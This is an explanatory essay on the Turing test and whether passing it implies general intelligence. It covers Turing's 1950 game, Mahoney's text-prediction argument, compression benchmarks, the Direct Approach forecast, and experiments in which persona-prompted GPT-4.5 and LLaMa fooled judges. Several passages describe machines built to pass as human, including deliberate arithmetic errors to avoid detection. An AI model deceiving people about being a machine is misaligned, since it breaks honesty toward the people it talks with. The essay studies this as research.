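# Does passing the Turing test imply general intelligence, and what do vision, music and robotics add?

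## The Turing test and the chain of argument from text to general intelligence

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a judge converses in text with a hidden machine and a hidden person and must say which is the person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. For decades no program came near passing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, revived an old argument about the test. It holds that a program that predicts text well enough will answer as people do and so pass the test, that passing implies general intelligence, and that a program with general intelligence can do the work people do. A common objection is that this argument considers only text, which leaves out seeing, hearing and handling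 things.

### The imitation game

Turing began with a party game for a man, a woman and a judge. The judge sits apart from the other two, knows them only as X and Y, and questions both to work out which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge, probably best by telling the truth, though the man can also claim to be the woman. The answers are typed, ideally on a teleprinter linking two rooms, so that the judge can't hear the players' voices. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which gives the now familiar game in which the judge must tell a machine pretending to be human from a real person.

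The judge may ask about anything. In Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the player declines, saying he never could write poetry), sets a chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player takes about thirty seconds to add the numbers and gives an answer that is off by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he writes that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. The machine's task is to give the answer a person would give, which is not always the best one.

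Turing left the standard for success somewhat open. He asked whether the judge would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man and the woman, which measures the machine against a human deceiver. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a prediction about progress, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out, although many people have taken the figure for the pass mark. A machine that only just fulfilled the prediction would still lose most of its games. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes both readings and a third, in which the machine must do better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human.

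In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran the game with language models and counted a pass when judges did no better than chance at picking out the human. This is the most convenient definition of a pass, because chance is fixed at 50 per cent and needs no separate game between a man and a woman as a baseline. But it doesn't specify the length of the conversation or the skill of the judge, and both matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a pass as probabilistic evidence of intelligence, which is weak after one short game against inexpert players and strong after many long games against skilled ones.

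According to Proudfoot, the 1950 game was one of three that Turing described. In the 1948 version, the players only played chess, and the judge had to tell a chess program from a human player. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he imagined a jury whose members each question one hidden player, either a machine or a person. Turing recognized that jurors in this version might answer "machine" every time without proper thought, for fear of the embarrassment of being fooled. Jones and Bergen expect the version with two hidden players to be harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a real person.

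Turing wanted average judges, not experts on machines. Gonçalves (*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, 2025) connects this with Turing's 1948 remark that people are little tempted to see intelligence in a thing whose behaviour they can explain and predict. On this account, experts would explain away a machine's success. Gonçalves also argues that Turing excluded machines built specifically to pass, and cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a form intended beforehand. Turing's 1950 paper seems less strict, since it describes a machine that makes deliberate arithmetic mistakes as "programmed for playing the game".

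### Why Turing chose text

Turing chose a typed channel because it draws a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing poorly in beauty competitions, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players may boast of their strength or charm, but the judge "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

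His other reason was that questions can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and follow-up questions can explore a subject in depth. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. In his example, the examiner asks the author of a sonnet why it says "a summer's day" and not "a winter's day". The author replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick would not mind. A machine that had only memorised answers would soon run out of suitable replies to follow-up questions like these.

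The two reasons conflict somewhat. The judge can ask about nearly every human activity, including swimming and bricklaying, but gets only verbal answers. Turing saw this as a merit of the design, though his critics have often considered it the main defect.

Gonçalves reports that Turing had been content with chess as a first testing ground until two critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, objected in 1949. They were not impressed by chess, which follows fixed rules, and demanded mastery of human language. Turing took up that demand by basing his game on conversation.

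Turing also did not think that a machine had to do without a body. He had considered embodiment, which means having a body that can sense and act in the physical world, two years before he proposed the test. *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes a 1948 report in which Turing proposed replacing the parts of a man one by one with machinery: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", with a large computer controlling the whole from a distance. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine but set it aside as too slow and impractical. He preferred to see what a brain more or less without a body could do, and suggested games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

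Turing ended his 1950 paper with the same choice. Researchers could start with an abstract activity like chess, or they could give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and wanted people to try both. He was not very concerned that a machine would lack eyes and legs, because Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, had shown that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

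Turing supposed that the brain uses most of its storage to retain visual impressions. He thought a machine could play the game well, "at any rate against a blind man", with about a billion binary digits of memory, half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. By specifying a blind opponent, he seems to admit that a sighted one might draw on something in conversation that the machine would lack.

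### Language models and general intelligence

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word, given the text so far. After "roses are", a good model gives "red" a high probability and "rod" a very low one. This example comes from Matt Mahoney's essay *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in 2009, when chatbots were still easy to identify as machines. To write, the model draws a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It answers a question by continuing a text that ends with the question.

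Such a model begins with poor predictions, and a training procedure adjusts it, over an enormous quantity of human writing, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Programmers do not write rules of grammar or facts about roses into it. Mahoney observes that people use real-world knowledge as well as rules of language to tell likely sentences from unlikely ones, and a program that matches their predictions has to capture the effects of both. The models in today's chatbots also go through further training, in which feedback on their answers changes how they respond. After that training, a model no longer simply continues a text as its human author might have done. It may need a persona prompt, which tells it to play a human character with a particular way of writing, before it sounds like a specific person.

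General intelligence ordinarily means competence across many kinds of cognitive task, at a depth comparable to people's. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not have it. The philosopher Keith Gunderson raised the issue of breadth in 1964. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, he compared someone who calls a machine intelligent because it succeeds at one game to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. The encyclopedia replies that conversation is an unusual game because playing it well takes memory, some arithmetic, a grasp of the rules of other games, a little politics and much else, all of it useful elsewhere.

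Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with general intelligence, but definitions differ on which abilities count. It is unclear from everyday usage whether sight and movement should be among them. Nobody doubts that blind people and people who cannot move have general intelligence, yet most people use their eyes and hands for much of what they do intelligently, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

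### The four links

The argument from text prediction to human work has four links:

1. Good enough text prediction yields humanlike answers.
2. Humanlike answers yield a pass.
3. A pass shows general intelligence.
4. General intelligence can do people's work.

Link 1 is a claim about what human writing contains and how much of it a program can extract. Mahoney argued for links 1 and 2 with a short derivation from the probabilities of questions and answers. Link 2 looks almost true by definition because the judge receives only the answers, but in practice how they are delivered can also reveal a machine. Jones and Bergen therefore delayed their models' messages to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type.

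Link 3 is the main philosophical step in the argument. It also goes beyond Turing's wording, since he wrote about thinking, not general intelligence. Proudfoot stresses that Turing took success in the game to be sufficient but not necessary for thinking, so a machine that fails may still think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which a judge could identify just by asking whether it was a machine. Jones and Bergen are more cautious about what success proves. They call the test a measure of humanlikeness, to be weighed with other evidence about intelligence.

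Link 4, from ability to employment, depends largely on the job. Some jobs can be done entirely through a computer, while others need someone on a roof or at a bedside. The argument can also reach employment without link 3. Jones and Bergen describe the test as fundamentally a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. If a job consists of short conversations, a machine that passes might take over part of it whether or not it is intelligent in any deeper sense. A machine that fails might also do so, since most employers don't need customers to believe they are dealing with a human.

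### Three objections that people run together

Someone who says "It has never seen or touched anything" may be making any of three different objections, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

One objection is that the judge would catch a machine without senses. The conversation would eventually turn to something people know from living in a body, and the machine's answer would not sound human. If this is right, link 1 fails, because predicting text, however well, would not produce humanlike answers on such matters. The cognitive scientist Robert French proposed questions designed to expose a machine in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some examples, such as whether "Flugblogs" would do as the name of a breakfast cereal and how pens rate as weapons. Experiments can test this objection. Jones and Bergen obtained passes from two language models with persona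 prompts, in five-minute text conversations judged by students and paid online participants. That is evidence against the objection for short conversations with lay judges, but it does not settle how a machine would fare in a long examination by someone who knew what to ask.

People who say that a machine could pass without understanding anything are disputing link 3, though they can accept that its answers are perfect. In the best-known example, John Searle's Chinese Room, someone who knows no Chinese produces the replies of a Chinese speaker by following a program by hand. The objection threatens link 3 if general intelligence includes understanding. If it means only competence, the objector must also show that a machine without understanding would fail at tasks the judge did not think to set. Link 4 is less vulnerable to the objection, because an employer pays for work done properly and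 seldom asks what the worker experienced while doing it.

Finally, a machine could pass, and even understand, and still be unable to see a crack in a wall, play the violin or build a shed. This objection challenges link 4, because much human work requires abilities like these. It also challenges link 3 for anyone whose definition of general intelligence includes perception and physical skill. Turing conceded that a machine could pass without such abilities when he ruled out practical demonstrations, and Mahoney did the same when he limited his argument to systems that read and write. Mahoney listed how to swim, how to recognise a particular face and how to recognise a new smell as knowledge that no one can acquire through words, and he could think of no verbal test for any of them.

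People often object both that a machine without senses would be caught in conversation and that passing a typed test doesn't show that a machine can see or build things. These objections are hard to reconcile. If a machine needs senses to converse, then one that passes has senses or an adequate substitute, and the typed test is stricter than it looks. If it doesn't need them, passing doesn't show whether it can see. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a human in perception and physical action as well as conversation. But Harnad also thought a machine would probably need full robotic capacities to converse successfully at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone would then need the Total Turing Test.

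## How a text predictor could answer like a person

Matt Mahoney, who writes programs that compress text, argued in 1999 that a program that predicts text well enough can pass the Turing test. His later rationale gives the full derivation, which covers the first two links of the chain. The derivation works for a perfect predictor, but real predictors make errors, and the usual score for text prediction doesn't show how quickly a judge could notice them.

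### From probabilities to answers

Mahoney starts with the probability P(s) that a person would say or write a given string of text s. A string can be a word, a paragraph or a whole dialogue. Nobody can list these probabilities, but Mahoney argues that people must know them implicitly, because human speech and writing follow them by definition. For example, English speakers are more likely to say "recognize speech" than "reckon eyes peach", although they sound nearly the same.

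Suppose that a program can compute P(s) for any string, and that the judge asks question q. For each possible answer a, the program takes the probability of the question followed by that answer and divides it by the probability of the question alone:

P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q)

The result is the share of times that people asked question q give answer a. The program then picks an answer at random, using these shares as probabilities. If P is the human distribution, the program's answers have the same distribution as a person's, so the judge cannot tell from the text which player wrote it.

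Suppose the question q is "What did you have for breakfast?" and has a probability of 0.0001 (all figures here are invented). The question followed by "Toast" has a probability of 0.00004, by "Cereal" 0.00003, by "Nothing" 0.00002, and by anything else 0.00001. Dividing each by 0.0001 gives 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, so the program answers "Toast" four times in ten. If it does, and the judge asks again later, q is now the whole conversation so far, including that first answer. This makes "Toast, as I said" much more probable than "Cereal", so the program will probably stay consistent.

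A program that gave the most likely answer every time would be detectable, because people sometimes give unusual answers, such as cold curry when asked what they had for breakfast. Suppose the judge asks ten unrelated questions, and 40 per cent of people give the most likely answer to each. A person gives the most likely answer all ten times with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, whereas the program always does. For a judge who began undecided, four such answers make the odds 39 to 1 that the player is a machine.

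Some judges would not notice that a machine always answers "Toast". In his 1999 paper *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney imagined a judge who has expectations about human answers and decides that the player whose answers surprise her less is the human. The surprise of an answer with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. With the breakfast figures, a real person's answers average 1.85 bits of surprise, while "Toast" every time averages only 1.32 bits. This judge would tend to choose the machine over the person, even though her expectations are exactly right. Mahoney concluded that a machine can win without reproducing the human distribution. That is true against a judge who only looks for implausible answers, but not against one who also checks whether the answers are too typical.

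### The two assumptions about the judge

The derivation in Mahoney's rationale assumes that the judge and the human player share the same P, so they would answer any question the same way. It also assumes that the judge evaluates answers with P, so she recognises when an answer differs from the one she would give. Mahoney claims that relaxing either assumption makes the test easier for the machine. If people differ from one another, the judge will attribute some of the machine's oddities to normal variation. If the judge is worse at recognising humanlike answers than at producing them, she will miss some of the machine's errors.

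Neither assumption is necessary if the predictor is perfect. When two players' answers have identical distributions, no judge can do better than chance at telling them apart, whatever her habits or skill. The assumptions matter only for an imperfect predictor, and in that case Mahoney's claim is only partly right. Because people vary, a judge may overlook some errors, such as an unusual answer to a question about what the player ate for breakfast. She is less likely to overlook a fragment of a website's navigation menu, because hardly anyone would answer that way.

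Mahoney also considers only judges who fall short of his second assumption, but a judge can exceed it. Someone who has spent months talking to language models knows how both models and people tend to answer, and can weigh how likely an answer is to come from each. She gets more evidence from the same answer than a judge who relies only on her sense of what people say. A judge who knows the human player personally also has an advantage, because a program that models people in general would have trouble imitating a specific person, such as her brother.

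A model trained on web pages learns the distribution of text on web pages, where a question is often followed by another question, as in an exam or a quiz. The formula therefore gives the answers a person would give in conversation only if the preceding text makes clear that this is a conversation with a person. Persona prompts supply some of that context.

### Shannon's guessing game

To judge how close a program comes to predicting text as well as people do, we need a measure of how predictable text is. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, devised one in the early 1950s. He showed people part of a passage and had them guess the next character until they were right, then move on to the following one. There were 27 possible characters, the 26 letters without capitals and the space. The more guesses people need for a character, the more information it carries.

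From the number of guesses, Shannon estimated the entropy of English, which is the lowest average number of bits per character that any predictor can achieve. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives the formulas. If p₁ is the share of characters that the subject gets at the first guess, p₂ the share at the second, and so on, then the entropy H lies between two bounds:

Σ k(pₖ − pₖ₊₁) log₂ k ≤ H ≤ −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

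The upper bound comes from imagining that the subject has an identical twin. One twin guesses each character until correct and lists the number of guesses, such as 1, 1, 4, 1. The other makes the same guesses in the same order, stops at each count, and so recovers the text. The list therefore contains all the information in the text, so encoding the text need not take more bits than encoding the list. If a subject needed one guess for 80 per cent of characters, two for 10 per cent, three for 5 per cent and four for 5 per cent (invented figures again), the bounds would be 0.5 and 1.02 bits per character. Shannon calculated bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 from his subjects' guesses.

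The lower of these figures is much less reliable because, as Liu points out, it holds only if the subject guesses as well as possible. A text that alternates between two symbols has no uncertainty, yet a subject who deliberately guessed wrong first each time would produce a "lower bound" of 2 bits. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced the guesses with bets, which let people express how confident they were, and also arrived at no more than 1.3 bits. Mahoney suspects that this is too high because gamblers overrate unlikely events. From his own simulations of Shannon's game, he estimated the entropy at about 1 bit per character, and he found that capitals and punctuation add about a quarter of a bit.

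### Why compression measures prediction

A text predictor can be used to compress text, and better predictions make a smaller file. If the predictor gave probability p to the character that came next, the compressor needs log₂(1/p) bits to record it. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half, about 10 bits for one in a thousand, and about 0.015 bits for 99 per cent.

Arithmetic coding lets a compressor encode a character in a fraction of a bit. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next characters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual character, divides that part in the same way for the next one, and so on to the end of the text. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text. Probable text leaves a wide interval, so a few binary digits are enough to specify a number within it. The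 decompressor recovers the characters by making the same predictions and dividing the intervals in the same way. Mahoney notes that people cannot compress text like this, however well they predict it, because no two people assign exactly the same probabilities, and even one person's estimates change from moment to moment.

In 2006 Mahoney launched the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which ranks programs by how much they compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. The size of the decompressor counts too, so a program can't win by containing a copy of the file. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter funds a related contest, the Hutter Prize, which now uses the same file and limits computing time and memory.

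The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers, illustrates why prediction can require understanding. It blanks out twelve words in a passage about web documents. A reader can fill some blanks by copying nearby words. But blank 7, in the phrase "of which there are [7] types", comes just before a list of two types, and filling it takes some grasp of counting.

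But a predictor may get a good score mostly from easier patterns. *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026) observes that winning programs often exploit the file's formatting and Wikipedia's conventions, and that nobody knows whether they are learning syntax, meaning or only formatting. Mahoney's 1999 paper suggests a way to find out. He scrambled two English novels by swapping letters within words, then words, then phrases, and measured how much each compressor's output grew. It grew more for the better compressors, which showed that they used grammar and meaning as well as spelling. But he tested 1990s programs on plain prose, so the result is only weak evidence about current winners, which compress a file full of markup.

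### Why a good score is not a humanlike distribution

The scores have improved a great deal. In Mahoney's 1999 tests the best program scored 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland* and 1.94 on *Far from the Madding Crowd*, both reduced to Shannon's 27 characters. By July 2009 the leading program on Mahoney's benchmark had compressed enwik9 to about 1.02 bits per character. In 2023 the program nncp, which uses a small neural network of the same general type as today's language models, reached a compression ratio of 0.107, or 0.86 bits per character. The record under the Hutter Prize's stricter rules is 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per character, according to *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. All the scores from 2009 on fall within Shannon's range for people, yet none of these compressors has passed a Turing test.

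Part of the explanation is that nobody has measured how well people predict enwik9, as Mahoney acknowledged. The Hutter Prize's suggestion that people might compress it to 75 megabytes is just Shannon's lower figure of 0.6 bits per character multiplied by a billion characters. About a quarter of the file is tables, links and other markup, which Shannon's subjects never had to guess. A score of 0.86 on enwik9 is therefore not directly comparable with 1.3 on lower-case prose.

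The best text predictors are also missing from these rankings, because they are too large. According to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, if a program's own size counts, a model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text must compress 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size, and enwik9 is only 0.001 terabytes.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on ordinary web text. In the first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token (a word or piece of text) and were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time, and a model about a thousandth of its size still beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people who each made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored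 between 26 and 32 per cent. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so some of the gap may come from the awkward way models cut text into pieces.

Guessing the top token doesn't test the rest of a predictor's probabilities, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment. They showed 54 people two candidate tokens, one real and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. From the answers, they estimated that people predict text worse than GPT-2-small, a weak model by the standards of the time. They acknowledge that the estimate came from only 120 passages, that some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and that the method penalises people for stating probabilities badly as well as for predicting badly. Even so, the two experiments together make it hard to argue that people predict ordinary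 web text better than language models do.

GPT-2 still wrote much less coherently than the people it beat at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must assign the right probability to every plausible one, including names and facts that few people know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than people can, and that a good predictor may still be poor at planning.

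A "human-level" score is ambiguous, because the person in a Turing test produces text, while the person in Shannon's game predicts someone else's. Whatever a person writes is human text by definition, but people are mediocre at predicting what others will write. Mahoney's derivation requires a program to match the distribution of human text, and a program that only predicts as well as a person has not done that.

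A predictor's score has two components:

score = entropy of the text + divergence

The entropy is the unpredictability that no predictor can remove. The divergence is the amount that the predictor's errors add to the score, and it is zero only if the predictor's distribution is identical to the human one. Since nobody knows the entropy exactly, nobody can calculate the divergence from the score.

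A small difference in score can also hide an obvious fault. Suppose a model is perfect except that, one time in a hundred, it produces a token no person would write at that point. On human text, this adds log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits per token, to its score. At about 4.5 characters per token, that is 0.003 bits per character, which is small next to a score of 0.86. In conversation, though, the model would write something inhuman about once every hundred tokens, and a single instance would be enough to expose it.

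### How small errors add up

The divergence determines how long a model can pass as a person in conversation. An ideal judge knows exactly how probable each token is from a person and from the model. As she reads, she keeps a running tally, in bits, of the evidence that a person is writing. If a person would write the next token with probability 0.02 and the model with probability 0.01, the odds in favor of a person double, and the tally rises by 1 bit. If the probabilities are reversed, the odds halve and the tally falls by 1 bit. The tally varies from token to token, but when a person is writing it rises on average by D bits per token, where D is the divergence.

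A judge who starts at even odds and wants to reach 20 to 1 needs log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The average number of tokens she must read is therefore roughly

4.3 / D

This is a simplified version of the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Halving the divergence doubles the length of text the judge needs. Real judges miss much of the evidence, and a simple way to allow for this is to assume that they get a fixed fraction of what the ideal judge gets from each token.

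| Divergence (bits per token) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a judge ten times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 | 430 |
| 0.01 | 430 | 4,300 |
| 0.001 | 4,300 | 43,000 |

Liu's conversion of 0.85 words per token makes 430 tokens about 365 words. So a model with a divergence of 0.01 would pass as human in a short exchange with an ideal judge, but probably not in a long interview.

The same arithmetic suggests why compressors at 0.86 bits per character are far from passing. Liu finds that most estimates of the entropy of English cluster around 0.8 bits per character, while an extrapolation from language models gives 0.54. If the entropy of enwik9 were also 0.8, the best compressor would have a divergence of about 0.27 bits per token, and an ideal judge would identify it within about 16 tokens. If the entropy were 0.54, the judge would need about three. These figures are rough because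 the estimates come from different kinds of text, but on either estimate the judge would need little more than a sentence at most.

The formula describes a judge who reads passively, but a judge in the Turing test chooses the questions. A model might have a very low divergence on small talk and a high one on questions about, say, the layout of a familiar room. A clever judge would go straight to questions about the room, so the average divergence over ordinary text could be a poor guide to how long the model would go undetected.

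The formula also relies on the evidence in text that a person wrote, but the judge reads the machine's text too. For the imaginary model with one inhuman token in a hundred, the divergence of 0.0145 implies that an ideal judge needs about 300 tokens of a person's writing to conclude that the model didn't write it. If she reads the model's own output instead, she will be certain after about 100 tokens on average. For models very close to the human distribution, Liu treats the evidence per token as approximately equal in both cases, which is reasonable if the errors are small and spread evenly. Errors can also compound in conversation, where a predictor must build on whatever it has already written. Its score doesn't capture this, because researchers measure it by giving the predictor real human text at every step.

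### The Direct Approach and its forecast

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) turned this calculation into a method for forecasting AI progress that they called the Direct Approach. They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a trained expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be able to do whatever it takes to write such papers. The more text the expert needs to tell them apart, the more of the scientists' work the model can presumably take over.

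To connect this with computing power, they used a scaling law, a formula that other researchers had fitted to the scores of language models of many sizes:

score = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, T is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the score that remains however large the model and its training text become. Barnett and Besiroglu treated E as the entropy of the text, so the other two terms together are the divergence. They could then estimate the divergence from a given amount of computing power, and use it to estimate how long the model's text can be before a judge identifies it.

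The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* from Epoch AI, the research organisation where both authors worked, added estimates of future spending, hardware and algorithms. It forecasts "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. In this forecast, the required text is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens long, with a typical scientific paper as the reference point. Human judges are about 53 times slower than an ideal judge at the median, with a wide range on either side. In the middle of these ranges, at about 21,000 tokens, a language model would need a divergence of roughly 0.011 bits per token.

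Both numbers came from polls of Epoch's own staff, because nobody had measured them. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring how slow judges are by having volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 per cent sure who wrote it. Liu sees a problem with the comparison, because an ideal judge needs the probability of each phrase in human text, and no one can calculate that for phrases that happen never to have occurred. Liu worked backwards from a large online guessing game and estimated the slowdown at a factor of only 5 to 14.

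The forecast is very sensitive to such inputs. In May 2023 its median date was 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The version now on Epoch AI's website gives a median of 2029 and a 57 per cent chance by 2030. Epoch AI's list of changes includes faster growth in spending and algorithms, and an adjustment because the method gives an upper bound, but no new evidence about judges or the required length of text. Liu applied the same reasoning in January 2024 without assuming better algorithms, and calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to write humanlike scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. With inputs from a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, the model gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves put the chance at 3.75 per cent when asked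 directly.

The forecast is hard to check against events because its median date is still in the future, and because the definition of transformative AI depends on what would happen after wide deployment, which people can dispute even about an existing system. The passes that Jones and Bergen obtained in five-minute conversations are consistent with the general idea that better models can pass as human for longer. But they are weak evidence for the scaling calculation, because the models had been trained further after text prediction and were following persona prompts.

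Developers have also departed from the route the calculation describes by training models further on feedback, which can make a model more useful even as its text diverges further from human writing. The Direct Approach allows for this in principle. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, stresses that being indistinguishable from an expert programmer would be sufficient for having the skill but not necessary, and Barnett and Besiroglu make the same point about programs that play Go brilliantly but not at all like people. Liu likewise concluded from the enormous estimated cost that the first AGI would need something besides more text and computing power, a conclusion that has held up better than the cost estimate.

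Forecasters in 2026 mostly rely on other evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programming, and also considers AI companies' revenue and the length of the tasks that models can complete. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the group's forecasters had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The new date is close to Epoch AI's median of 2029, but the two forecasts concern different milestones and use different evidence, so their agreement does little to confirm the Direct Approach. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett himself described the approach as "a very speculative framework".

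### Hutter's theorem

Mahoney's rationale also contains a more ambitious argument, under the heading "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence". If the argument worked, it would connect text prediction to general intelligence without a judge. It relies on a theorem Hutter proved in 2000.

The theorem concerns an agent, which could be a person or a machine, in an environment it doesn't understand. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. In Mahoney's summary, the best strategy is to assume that the environment is controlled by the shortest program consistent with everything observed so far, and to act accordingly. Finding the shortest program that reproduces some data is the same as compressing the data as far as possible, which connects compression to intelligent behaviour.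 Hutter called the ideal agent AIXI, and no computer can implement it exactly. A version with limits on the time and length of the programs is computable, but the work doubles with every additional bit of program length.

The data in this theorem are all of the agent's own observations. For a robot, they would include camera images, touch, the results of its movements and its rewards. Wikipedia instead records what other people thought worth writing down, without what a reader did next or how well it turned out. A program that compressed Wikipedia perfectly would have found the best short description of Wikipedia, but the theorem doesn't imply that the program could act well anywhere else.

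Prediction is only half of what the theorem requires, even for an agent with the right data. The Hutter Prize's page informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and it says that rational action requires combining compression with decision theory. A text predictor has no goal of its own in this sense. It can continue a text in which someone pursues a goal, but the continuation reproduces what that person would probably do, which is often not the best thing to do.

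Hutter's agent would not necessarily pass the Turing test if its reward didn't depend on seeming human. It would have no reason to get a sum wrong like the player in Turing's example. The Hutter Prize's stated aim is rational intelligence, not imitation of a human brain. Mahoney's derivation needs a program whose answers have the same distribution as people's, including their mistakes, so his argument and Hutter's support different kinds of machine.

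Hutter considered including images and sound in the contest. He left them out partly because most of the compression would then involve modelling physics, and partly because he finds it plausible that anything a person can demonstrate through text can also be learnt through text. The theorem does not support this last claim, which is about what text contains.

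## What happened when the test was run

In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse odd replies. The organisers also used Turing's 70 per cent prediction as the pass mark. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, cite the contest as an example of how loosely most tests have followed Turing's instructions.

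Language models then made the test much harder for judges. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with one hidden partner. Players correctly judged whether the partner was a human or a bot in 68 per cent of games, but in only 60 per cent of games against a bot. Tests with two hidden players have produced both clear passes and a clear failure. The results depend heavily on how the researchers instructed the model and on what the judges looked for.

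### Passes in five and fifteen minutes

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments with 489 people. The March 2025 preprint covered only the five-minute games, for which Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to a person and one to a program, and could send messages of up to 300 characters to each. The median conversation had only eight messages. The judge then said which player was human, how confident they were, and why.

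The programs were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows handwritten rules. ELIZA tested whether judges could recognise a weak machine. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the program as the human. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Program | Persona prompt | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
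| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both models passed when given a persona prompt, because neither group of judges did significantly better than chance at telling them from real people. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen explain that a judge compares each player with her own idea of what people and machines are like, and a program can fit her idea of a person better than a real person. They add that the human players might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

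Judges took ELIZA for the human 23 per cent of the time. Carelessness does not seem to explain all of these choices, because some judges said ELIZA was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They expected an AI to behave like a modern chatbot, and the sixty-year-old program did not.

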